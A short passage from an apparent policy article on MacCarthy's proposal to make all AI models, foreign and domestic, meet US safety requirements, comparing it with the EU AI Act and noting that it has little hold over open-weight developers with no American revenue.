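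MacCarthy would go further and make all models, foreign and domestic, meet American safety requirements before companies could offer them in the United States. He thinks this would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate and the US government more leverage in its talks with China. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign providers the same way. The approach treats competitors equally, but it works best on companies that want American customers. A developer that uploads its weights and earns nothing from American users would lose little by ignoring it.
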